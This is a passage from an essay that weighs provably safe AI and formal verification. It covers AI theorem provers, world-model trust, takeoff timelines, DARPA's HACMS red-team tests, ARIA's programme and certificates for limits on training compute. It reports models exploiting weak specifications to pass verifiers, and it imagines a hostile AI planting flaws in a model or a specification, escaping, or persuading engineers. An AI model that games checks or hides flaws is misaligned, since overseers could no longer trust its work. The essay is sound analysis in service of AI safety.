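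*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, July 2026) reports that an AI agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. The agent had no human help, but people had already proved these lemmas, so the underlying model may have seen some of the proofs in training.

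*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a broader test in August, in which AI agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects, each with several connected parts. The best agent completed 27 of them, but it could not prove any specifications in the hardest projects. Ye and colleagues found that the agents tackled each specification separately and did not build up the shared lemmas that a large proof needs. AI is therefore still weakest at the kind of work that took 80% of the human effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof, which was proving facts that hold throughout the kernel.

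Specialised provers may be further ahead than general models. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 claim by the company Harmonic that its prover Aristotle scored 96.8% on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. In the vericoding test, the nine general models together solved 25% of the same set. But the 96.8% figure is Harmonic's own, and the two tests may have been run under different conditions.

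AI has improved even faster at writing mathematical proofs. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cited a rise in scores from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems. Bursuc and colleagues note that the best score had reached 99.6% by August 2025.

A machine-made proof counts as evidence here only if a proof checker has accepted it, since a proof in ordinary prose may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. According to Tan, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs, and Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in 2025, also with formally verified proofs. Tan also credits Aristotle with formal proofs for two open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, numbers 728 and 1026.

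### The objection that help will come too late

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he sees much less evidence that AI will help soon. If only an AI far beyond human level could build the models, the help would come too late, because that AI would itself be the danger. He doubts that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, because human experts have spent millions of hours on subjects such as physics and biology, and their models are still far from what such proofs require.

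This objection matters when modelling and measurement make up much of the work. They didn't for seL4, whose specification took only four months, so nearly all the work would have disappeared if AI could have written the proof without human effort. But seL4's designers could decide how the kernel should behave, whereas the behaviour of a power grid or a human cell has to be measured and modelled. Suppose a guarantee for a grid takes ten person-years of modelling and measurement and ten of proof. Automating the proof would then only halve the work, and no benchmark for proofs would show how quickly AI can do the rest.

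Writing specifications can be slow even in mathematics, where every term has an exact definition. Tan describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that used Lean to check a new theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze. Expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the project's key intermediate theorem into Lean.

AI was also poor at this work in 2025. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter, describes a benchmark in which models had to write a specification, a program and a proof from a description in ordinary language. The best model passed less than 4% of the time, though the models tested included o3-mini, which is now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The newsletter also calls for funding for an organisation that gets specifications from people and checks them, and raises the question of whether anyone is already doing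 this.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that people don't need a dangerous AI to build the models. Narrow assistants could suggest parts of a model on an expert's instructions and propose edits, and other systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses. She compares this to the help programmers already get from AI. She also argues that an AI that is good at formal methods would not necessarily cause a fast takeoff, because such abilities were already appearing without one.

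Progress on proofs has supported Ammann. AI became far better at them between 2024 and 2026, and this did not require AI far beyond human level. The evidence on modelling is weaker. Ammann's main example is WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes programs to describe simple, game-like environments, which are much easier to model than a grid.

The best modelling assistants may not be narrow, either. Zhang and colleagues trained a small specialist, but Kan and Ye and colleagues used general-purpose coding agents. If the most capable assistants turn out to be general-purpose, people will have to decide how far to trust a model written by the kind of AI they are trying to control.

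### Why a proof needs less trust than a model

People can accept a correct proof even from an AI with hostile aims, because a proof checker goes through every step, but they cannot accept a world model from it in the same way.

Suppose such an AI wrote the model of the water tank and gave the inflow a range of 2 to 5, even though its data showed that the inflow reaches 8 after heavy rain. A proof that the tank cannot overflow would still pass. No checker could find the error by examining the model alone, because the model is consistent and the error shows up only when it is compared with the real pipe. Likewise, an AI that writes the specification can leave out the village downstream, and every proof will still be valid.

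Machines can catch some errors in specifications. In Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this test won't find a missing requirement, because leaving one out makes a specification easier to satisfy.

Tan's experiments show what an AI may do with such an omission. He rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he then found that they were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. He filtered out the weak tasks and trained a model on the rest with several attempts at each, which raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The models needed no hostile aim to exploit the weak specifications, because the training rewarded any program that passed. An AI that wrote its own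 specification could deliberately include a weakness and use it later.

Ammann therefore opposes fully automating world modelling and wants people to be able to audit every model. This limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose a model of a grid has 50,000 lines, two experts must check each line, and an expert can check 100 lines a day. The audit takes 1,000 working days, or ten weeks for a team of twenty, even if AI wrote the model in an hour. A larger team would be faster up to a point, but somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together. Other AI systems could help look for mistakes, although they might overlook the same ones.

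### The bet on an unpickable lock

One proposed bet concerns how soon the method could be applied to a simple physical object. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Even for an object this small, the proof would need a model of the metal parts and of the tools an attacker might use. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet that either nobody would attempt it, it would fail in design or manufacture, or somebody would pick the lock.

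Omohundro declined to bet. He said he was claiming that such projects should happen, not that they would, and that he saw no huge barriers to them. Goldhaber accepted, with $1,000 of his money against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and has made at least three matching locks.
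- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anybody made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each man gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are all secure, and the people who try to pick the lock may study the design beforehand.
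- A member of the team that runs LessWrong settles disputes, and expected to follow a majority vote of the team.

Goldhaber later wrote that his estimate of success had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical engineering to start within six months, but none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. If we ignore the charity outcome, he needed a one-in-eleven chance of success (about 9%) to break even. The discussion contains no record of a lock or a winner. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

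If no lock appears, that will be weak evidence that such a proof is impossible, since people may not have tried. It would still count against premise 6, which requires that people can do the work and that they actually do it. A power grid would take far more work than a lock, though it would also attract more money.

The forecasts in *Provably Safe AI* have also had mixed results. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems in about two years. That forecast looks roughly right. They also described a hopeful scenario in which groups trained an AI in 2025 to generate verified replacements for existing software and chips, and software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared worldwide. But Tan reports that in 2026 Anthropic claimed its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across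 every major operating system and web browser.

Another commenter thought the full programme would need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work if it progressed as fast as forecast, and that people could decide beforehand what they wanted it to build. The commenter accepted that AI could automate much of the work, but worried more about changing how people work and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro conceded that how people would respond was "the great unknown".

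### The range of AI that the method is for

Even guarantees that are ready on time will not last indefinitely, because Ammann's range ends where AI can discover new physical principles by computation alone. The range begins above the level at which AI could significantly help people cause large-scale harm. Within it, an AI might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of the developer's computers and spread, or do research and improve itself. Ammann expects that current safety methods would probably not be enough for such systems.

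AI may already have reached the lower end of this range in at least one field. Tan recounts Anthropic's claim that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding assistant to spy on companies and government agencies, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. If this counts as significant help with large-scale harm, people already need guarantees that are not ready.

At the upper end, the problem is effects that the world model leaves out. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives an example from known physics. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A model of the chip as a purely digital device leaves this effect out, so a security proof based on that model would not cover the attack. Omohundro proposes adding the chip's electromagnetic and material physics to the model, but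 nobody could add an effect that only the AI had discovered.

How long AI stays within the range depends partly on whether discovering new physical principles requires new experiments. If it does, even a very capable AI would have to wait for laboratories to build equipment and take measurements, and a gatekeeper could slow discovery further by refusing to approve experiments whose results people cannot predict within safe limits. If existing data contain enough clues, the AI might need only more computing time.

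But the range also includes AI that can improve itself, and self-improvement is a likely cause of a fast takeoff. AI that reaches the middle of the range might therefore soon exceed it, unless the gatekeeper also prevents the AI from contributing to its successor.

### Takeoffs of weeks, a year and five years

Suppose AI spends half of the takeoff within Ammann's range. When it enters the range, a guarantee for a power grid still needs six months of work. Four of these months are for drafting and proof, which AI could cut to about a day. The other two are for audits and measurements that people have to do themselves. The guarantee is useful from the day it is finished until AI leaves the range:

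| Length of takeoff | Time in the range | Useful life if all six months of work remain | Useful life if only the two months of human work remain | Useful life if everything is ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 3 weeks | None | None | 3 weeks |
| One year | 6 months | None | 4 months | 6 months |
| Five years | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

In a six-week takeoff, only work finished beforehand would help. Faster proofs would make no difference, because the audit alone takes longer than AI spends in the range. The gatekeeper, monitors and backup controllers would also have to be in place already, with operators who know how to use them. Little of this exists for physical systems in late 2026, so premise 6 is probably false for a takeoff of this length that begins soon. It becomes more plausible if the takeoff begins many years from now and people use the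 time to prepare.

In a one-year takeoff, which is slower than a fast takeoff in the usual sense, Ammann's assistants could allow the guarantee to be finished four months before AI leaves the range. Without them, it would be finished just as AI leaves the range. Even with the assistants, if people find a serious omission during the audit and need another four months to correct the model and check it again, the guarantee will be finished too late to be useful. They would then be under strong pressure to approve a model they had not properly checked.

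In a five-year takeoff, people could finish the guarantee, learn from mistakes in less dangerous uses and revise it several times. But they would also have more time for testing and other safety methods, and would be more likely to get a second try after a serious failure. A slow takeoff therefore makes the guarantee easier to prepare but weakens the argument that it is needed because there is only one chance to get safety right.

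The time in the range need not depend only on how fast AI could advance. If developers stopped at a level the guarantees still covered, a guarantee ready beforehand could last as long as they kept to that limit. This would require a law, an agreement or a technical control that they could not easily evade (premise 7).

Without such a limit, the guarantee's value depends on what people can do before it lapses. Ammann hopes they could use AI within the range to secure critical infrastructure and make the rest of the transition more stable. In three weeks, an AI might write and verify a lot of software for a power grid, but engineers could not replace many of the grid's transformers, sensors and control computers.

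## Verified software and hardware as a more limited preparation

A less ambitious plan is to replace critical software and hardware with verified versions before powerful AI systems can break into them, without constraining the AI systems themselves. The proofs need a model of a computer and its attackers, but not of a city or a human body, and AI developers don't have to accept a gatekeeper. A proof about a program also remains valid when attackers become more intelligent, as long as its assumptions hold.

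The usual alternative to verification is to find bugs and fix them one at a time. According to ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann argues that such tools help attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders also have to install every fix, often on machines they can't easily switch off, and each fix removes only one vulnerability.

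A proof can exclude a whole class of bugs. For example, many attacks make a program write past the end of its reserved memory, which can let the attacker run their own code. A proof that the program never does this rules out this kind of bug. Ammann compares the task to the work programmers did before 2000 on software that stored years as two digits. Those programmers knew their deadline, but nobody knows when AI-driven attacks will become overwhelming.

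### DARPA's test on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The best evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its results, mainly for a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots. The programme also covered cars.

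DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the unprotected vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer, and sending it their own commands.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the new software had no such errors, and that it rejected any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

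In the second phase, the engineers made the test harder by adding a camera application running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, because most real vehicles contain unverified software. It shared a computer with the verified code that communicated with the ground station, and the seL4 kernel kept the two apart. DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights on the Linux side, as if they had already broken in there. After six weeks, they could not reach the verified side or disrupt either aircraft's flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but all the functions needed for flight kept working.

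In the third phase, the engineers added a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft within a set area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it arrived already installed on a camera.

Fisher and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the hardware was correct, and they excluded attackers with physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter, and the software obeyed anyone with valid credentials, whatever they intended. Human experts attacked the system for six weeks and failed, which is useful evidence about the assumptions behind the proofs, but a much more capable attacker might find one that is false.

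Verified software can still contain errors, as the compiler CompCert shows. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and CompCert has a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011, John Regehr reported that random testing had found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, Regehr's team had found none of the errors in its verified middle stages that they had found in those of every other compiler they tested.

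### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the broader aim of developing AI that worked through a gatekeeper and demonstrating it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. By April 2025 it had nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18m to a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper workflow needed.

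In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general models would soon gain many of the necessary skills by default. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. The agency moved the £18m to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

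ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. The original plan was to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. A gatekeeper would reduce risk only if people couldn't get equally dangerous AI without one. On its programme page, ARIA writes that rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that such AI "might not be made openly available". This also counts against premise 7, because a developer's gatekeeper does not restrict people who can run a similar model themselves.

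Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, she considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned instead to "societal resilience", which includes protecting the systems society depends on. The programme starts with cybersecurity and may later move on to machines such as medical devices and power equipment.

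ARIA initially offered £20m for this work and has since announced eight projects worth £22m. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders use the last week to learn from the attack and choose the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, and the builders must publish their specifications and proofs. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

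ARIA has not yet reported any results from the eight projects, though earlier work has laid some groundwork. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Galois, a formal methods company, is using ARIA funding to develop a more realistic test of AI's ability to verify software, because it thinks existing tests rely too much on toy examples. None of this work shows that AI-written proofs can protect a system under attack.

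Researchers elsewhere have started verifying software in everyday use. Ammann reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This theorem covers only files that the library itself compressed. An attacker can send any file, so protection against malicious files requires further proofs. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the Signal messaging app, according to the summary of his later talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

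### Whether better security is an AI safety agenda

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at many tasks, so people will keep using it and still have to deal with its risks. He also argues that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable, because somebody can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he adds that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one.

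One reply concerns the theft of model weights. A developer might want to use a powerful, trusted AI to slow a dangerous race, but a hostile state that stole a copy could use it to defeat that plan. The commenter who makes this argument thinks no leading laboratory is close to being secure against a determined state, and concludes that computer security is inseparable from AI safety. ARIA's call accordingly includes software that protects weights from theft and tampering.

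Another commenter points out that secure software helps with AI control, which means getting useful work from an AI that may be hostile while preventing it from doing harm. In HACMS, seL4 confined attackers who had full control of the Linux partition. Similar software could confine an AI agent, though unlike those attackers, the agent would need to communicate with people.

Verified software could also leave an escaped AI with fewer computers to copy itself onto, because it would have to find another way into any machine it could not break into through a bug. Ammann expects secure infrastructure to limit the damage that rogue people or AI systems could do, which might give society more time to respond. The break-ins of summer 2026 make this safety benefit easier to take seriously.

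These replies show that security can support AI safety, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that it doesn't make an AI's behaviour safe. If a developer's own AI is hostile, protecting its weights from theft doesn't stop it from deceiving the developer. The benefit of security depends on how much of the danger requires breaking into computers.

His other objection, which he had raised earlier, is that advocates change the subject. He says they use closed areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, and AI in general to argue that guarantees are important. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates. He also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair when the position paper was less than a year old, but the paper is now more than two years old.

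The plan to harden software mostly avoids the objection that it changes the subject, because HACMS is evidence that hardening software is feasible, and attacks on software are the reason it matters. But the claim is also much narrower. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, other social engineering and compromised suppliers. Even perfect software would leave the other 60–70%, and attackers who could no longer exploit bugs would probably use those other methods more often.

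### What secure machines leave open

An AI that can persuade an engineer to give it a password can get past a verified login system without exploiting a bug, because the password is correct. ARIA recommends other defences against deception, such as several independent layers of protection, but its proofs would not cover those defences.

An AI can also do harm with permissions it already has. Suppose a bank uses verified software that carries out every valid payment and rejects all others. An AI with authority to make payments could buy dangerous equipment or bribe officials, and the software would still work as specified. An extra rule, like the one the quadcopter's monitor enforces, can limit such harm, but only when people can state the rule, and a forbidden use of money is much harder to define than a geographical boundary.

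ARIA hopes to extend proofs from source code to the compiled program, the processor's instruction set and eventually the circuit design. Manufacturers typically describe an instruction set in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that become apparent when two processors behave differently. Even if the circuit design is verified, a manufacturing fault could still undermine the proofs, as could an electrical effect that the circuit model leaves out, such as the one used in a Rowhammer attack.

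Attackers can also target the proof checkers. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* (2026) reports that an AI model found errors in four of five popular verification tools (all but ACL2), and that each error could make a tool accept something false. ARIA therefore invites teams to verify the tools themselves.

Unverified older systems may be the largest gap in defenses during a fast takeoff. Suppose attackers can reach 1,000 programs in a company, and engineers have replaced 950 of them with verified versions. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of the other 50, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. With only ten unverified programs, the chance is still 65%. Isolation could limit what the AI does next, as it did on the quadcopter, but someone has to set it up beforehand.

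Replacing old software is difficult even when AI can write the proofs. Rules on medical devices slow updates, and some operators cannot tolerate the interruption. According to the same post, the real requirements for old software are often scattered across emails and bug reports, and even its users may not know everything it does. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because it's easier to write a program and its proof together.

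Engineers can instead put a small verified component in front of an old system. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. These connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet. The firewall could block unauthorised messages while the old equipment stayed in place. It would not stop an authorised message that triggered a bug in that equipment, unless the firewall's specification excluded such messages.

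Verified software also protects whoever controls the computer. If a hostile AI used stolen passwords to take over a secure data centre, people trying to regain control remotely would have fewer bugs to exploit. They would need another way to stop it, such as cutting the power.

Somebody has to pay to install verified software and hardware before a takeoff. Fisher and colleagues thought full proofs of correctness would probably remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurers required them. AI has made proofs cheaper since then, but a company that bears only part of the cost of a failure still has too little reason to replace software that appears to work.

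## Machine-checkable proofs as evidence for regulators and rivals

Premise 7 of the argument is that some law, agreement or technical control will hold developers to the guarantees. Proofs might make such a rule easier to enforce, because regulators and rivals can check a proof without trusting the developer who supplied it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as a reason to invest in the method, although she has since come to doubt that countries will agree on gatekeepers in time.

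### Why a certificate needs less trust than a test report

Suppose a developer reports that its AI refused all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test. A regulator who relies on the report has to believe that the developer ran every test, left out no failures, chose requests that were hard enough, and tested the same model that it sells. An auditor can confirm some of this, but needs expertise and access to the developer's systems, and everyone else then has to trust the auditor. Ammann adds that rivals can hardly rely on such tests unless the developer shares commercially or strategically sensitive data.

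A regulator can check a proof certificate by running a proof checker on its own computer. A rival company or a small country with no AI experts can do the same. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties. Countries ratified several of those treaties partly because each side could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

Running the checker takes little expertise, but understanding the theorem may take a lot. The checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so it would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as well as a proof that a power grid is safe. Someone on the regulator's side still has to read the theorem, decide whether it is the one that matters, and find out whether its assumptions are true.

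### Making the developer supply the evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants do. Society would set the acceptable level of risk, for example as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Developers would state all the assumptions behind their claims to meet that level, and regulators and the public could challenge them.

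Who has to supply the evidence matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. An unexamined system can go on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but it has to wait if the developer must show that it is safe. In a fast takeoff, a regulator would rarely have time to show that a new system is dangerous, so requiring the regulator to do so would let almost every system through.

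Tegmark and Omohundro compare their version to drug approval in the United States, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. They would automate enforcement by legally requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a valid proof of compliance. Because the hardware couldn't run any other code, enforcement wouldn't depend on developers fearing legal action.

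The comparison with drug regulation is a better argument for making AI developers show that their systems are safe than for requiring formal proofs. Drug regulators accept clinical trials, which are statistical tests on samples of patients, and a government could likewise accept test results as evidence that an AI system is safe.

### A pact to limit training compute

One of Ammann's examples is a guarantee that a computing cluster has used no more than a given number of operations to train an AI. Suppose two rival countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). One of them declares a cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second.

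Let C(M) be the number of operations used to train a model M, plus the total for any earlier model whose weights M started from. The statement to prove is that C(M) is at most 10^26 for every model M trained on the declared chips. Including the earlier model's total prevents a developer from evading the limit by training a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, saving the weights, and starting a "new" run of the same size from them. The second model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, which breaks the pact.

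The model of the chips consists of three assumptions:

1. Each chip has a counter that goes up by at least one for every operation and never goes down.
2. The chip keeps a separate count for each training run and records which saved weights the run started from.
3. The chip signs its readings with a secret key that nobody else has, and nobody can forge the signature.

The certificate has two parts. The first is a proof, made once for each type of chip, that the circuits and built-in software behave as the first two assumptions require. The second is a set of signed readings that the country sends at regular intervals. The rival checks the proof once with a proof checker. After that, a short program confirms the signatures, checks that there is a reading for every chip on the declared list, adds up the counts for each model and compares the totals with the limit. An ordinary laptop can do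 this in seconds or minutes.

Suppose a training run uses all the chips for 60 days. At full speed they could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the number of chips and the length of the run don't rule out a violation. The readings average 1.5 × 10^21 operations per chip, or 7.5 × 10^25 in total, which is within the limit. Even if every counter had missed a tenth of the operations, the true total would be only about 8.3 × 10^25. (With 10,000 chips, nobody would need the counters, because 60 days at full speed would come to about 5.2 × 10^25.)

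### What the certificate cannot show

The certificate covers only declared chips. If the country has another 50,000 in a secret building, the signatures are still valid and the totals still correct. At 30% of full speed, about 39,000 chips could reach the limit in 100 days. If manufacturers had sold five million such chips worldwide, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a secret run of this kind. They would need sales records, customs data, inspections and intelligence.

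Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency later asked countries for wider access, including to undeclared sites. Tegmark and Omohundro propose supply-chain controls so that factories sell only chips that enforce the rules, but these controls would not cover chips people already own.

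Even for a declared chip, someone has to establish that the proof describes that chip. Dickson asks, in a passage that Ammann quotes, how anyone can know that the machine described by the proof is "the one sitting in front of us". The manufacturer might have added a backdoor or made a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip's circuits. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which opens a backdoor once full. The published design doesn't contain the capacitor, so a proof about the design would not cover it.

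The limit is also only a proxy for what the rivals fear. A developer that finds a better training method can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. It could also train a new model on an older model's answers without using the older model's weights, and the statement above would not count the older model's training. The rivals could add a rule to cover this case, but only if they anticipated it.

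### Linking the proof to the machine

In answer to Dickson, Ammann proposes combining proof certificates with cryptographic authentication and special hardware. The simplest form is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. The technology is already in commercial use. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to the secure areas in Apple's and Intel's processors, which store keys and run protected code, and Nvidia has since sold AI chips that support attestation. But a signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted Intel's attestation keys and would have let an attacker sign false statements.

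The owner of a chip can also attack it physically, which is a serious problem when the owner is the party under inspection. Engineers can surround a chip with sensors that erase its keys if somebody opens the case, so the chip can no longer sign readings. Small devices that store bank keys already work this way. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which is far beyond what those devices offer. They also note that an attacker could trigger the sensors deliberately to disable machines.

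The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal combines these ideas. Each AI chip would share a tamper-evident enclosure with a secure processor, which would check that the chip follows agreed rules. People could update the rules later, so rivals could install the hardware before they agreed on a limit. Ammann said in early 2025 that flexHEG could make such guarantees possible. It is much less mature than attestation because it began as a design for future hardware and the enclosure would have to resist a government with unlimited access to the machine.

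### Proving a total without revealing it

A country may not want its rival to know how many training runs it has done or how large they were. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. He holds one in each hand, hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

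For the pact, each chip could publish its reading in encrypted form, and the country could prove that the encrypted readings add up to no more than 10^26. Cryptographers already have practical methods for proving this about a sum of 50,000 numbers. The rival would learn that the country had kept to the limit, but not by how much. It would still have to trust the chips that produced the readings.

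Proving every step of the training could remove the need for trusted counters, but it would take far more computation. If the proof takes 10,000 times as many operations as the computation it covers, a proof about the run of 7.5 × 10^25 operations would take 7.5 × 10^29, or 7,500 times the limit in the pact.

Proving the result of a single test is much more realistic. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each piece of text it reads. A test on a million pieces takes 8 × 10^17 operations, and a proof with the same overhead takes 8 × 10^21. A thousand of the chips in the example could do that in about seven hours at 30% of full speed. A regulator could ask the developer to publish a fingerprint of the model's weights before the regulator chooses the test text, and then demand a proof of the score. Because the fingerprint comes first, the developer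 could not swap in another model or train this one on the test.

### Models that prove their own answers

Zero-knowledge proofs grew out of interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks questions and a more powerful prover answers them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train an AI model to be the prover. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier that the answer is correct.

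They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. One way to prove this is to supply the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, then calculates 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, which is 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this result, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and it doesn't matter how the model found the answer.

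The verifier may ask random questions, which gives it a small chance of error. Its soundness error, s, is the highest probability that any prover, however powerful, could get it to accept a wrong answer. A model that convinces the verifier on a fraction β of inputs must be correct on at least a fraction β − s of inputs. If β is 95% and s is one in a million, the model must be correct on at least 94.9999% of inputs. Users also get a more useful guarantee about each individual answer, which an average test score can't provide. Whatever the question, a wrong answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and the user can discard answers that fail.

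Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. It can learn from records of conversations in which the verifier accepted a correct answer, or it can practise with the verifier and receive a reward whenever it passes. Neither method affects the soundness error, so poor training reduces the number of usable answers without letting more false ones through.

People have to write the verifier by hand for each task, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. That definition takes one line for the greatest common divisor, but nobody has one for "this plan harms nobody", except relative to a world model and a specification. The experiments so far concern simple arithmetic, and the theory is more developed than the practice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) continue this research. The first, which the British government's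 AI Security Institute supported through its Alignment Project, applies to AI safety a kind of interactive proof that requires little computation from either the prover or the verifier.

### Properties that people can certify now

With existing tools, a developer could prove that a small program enforces an access rule, or that a set of signed readings adds up to less than a limit. If its servers support attestation, it could also show that the model running on them has the same fingerprint as the one auditors tested. This would not show that the model is safe, but it would fix one weakness of the test report, which is that the regulator has to trust the developer to sell the same model that was tested.

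Dalrymple and colleagues think that verified sensors, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted locations may be feasible even if their more ambitious plans fail. These would need proofs about software and circuits, along with physical protection for the device. It is possible in principle to prove the largest models' test scores, or how a developer trained them, but such proofs still take too much computation for routine use.

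Nobody can certify that an AI has good intentions, that it isn't deceiving its developers, or that it will behave well after it becomes more capable. These properties have no agreed formal definitions, and even if they did, verifiers couldn't prove that a leading model's weights satisfy them. Rivals can therefore exchange evidence about how much computing power they have used and which rules their machines enforce, but not about whether their AI is trustworthy.

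### What governments and developers ask for in 2026

Several laws and commitments now ask for evidence about leading AI models:

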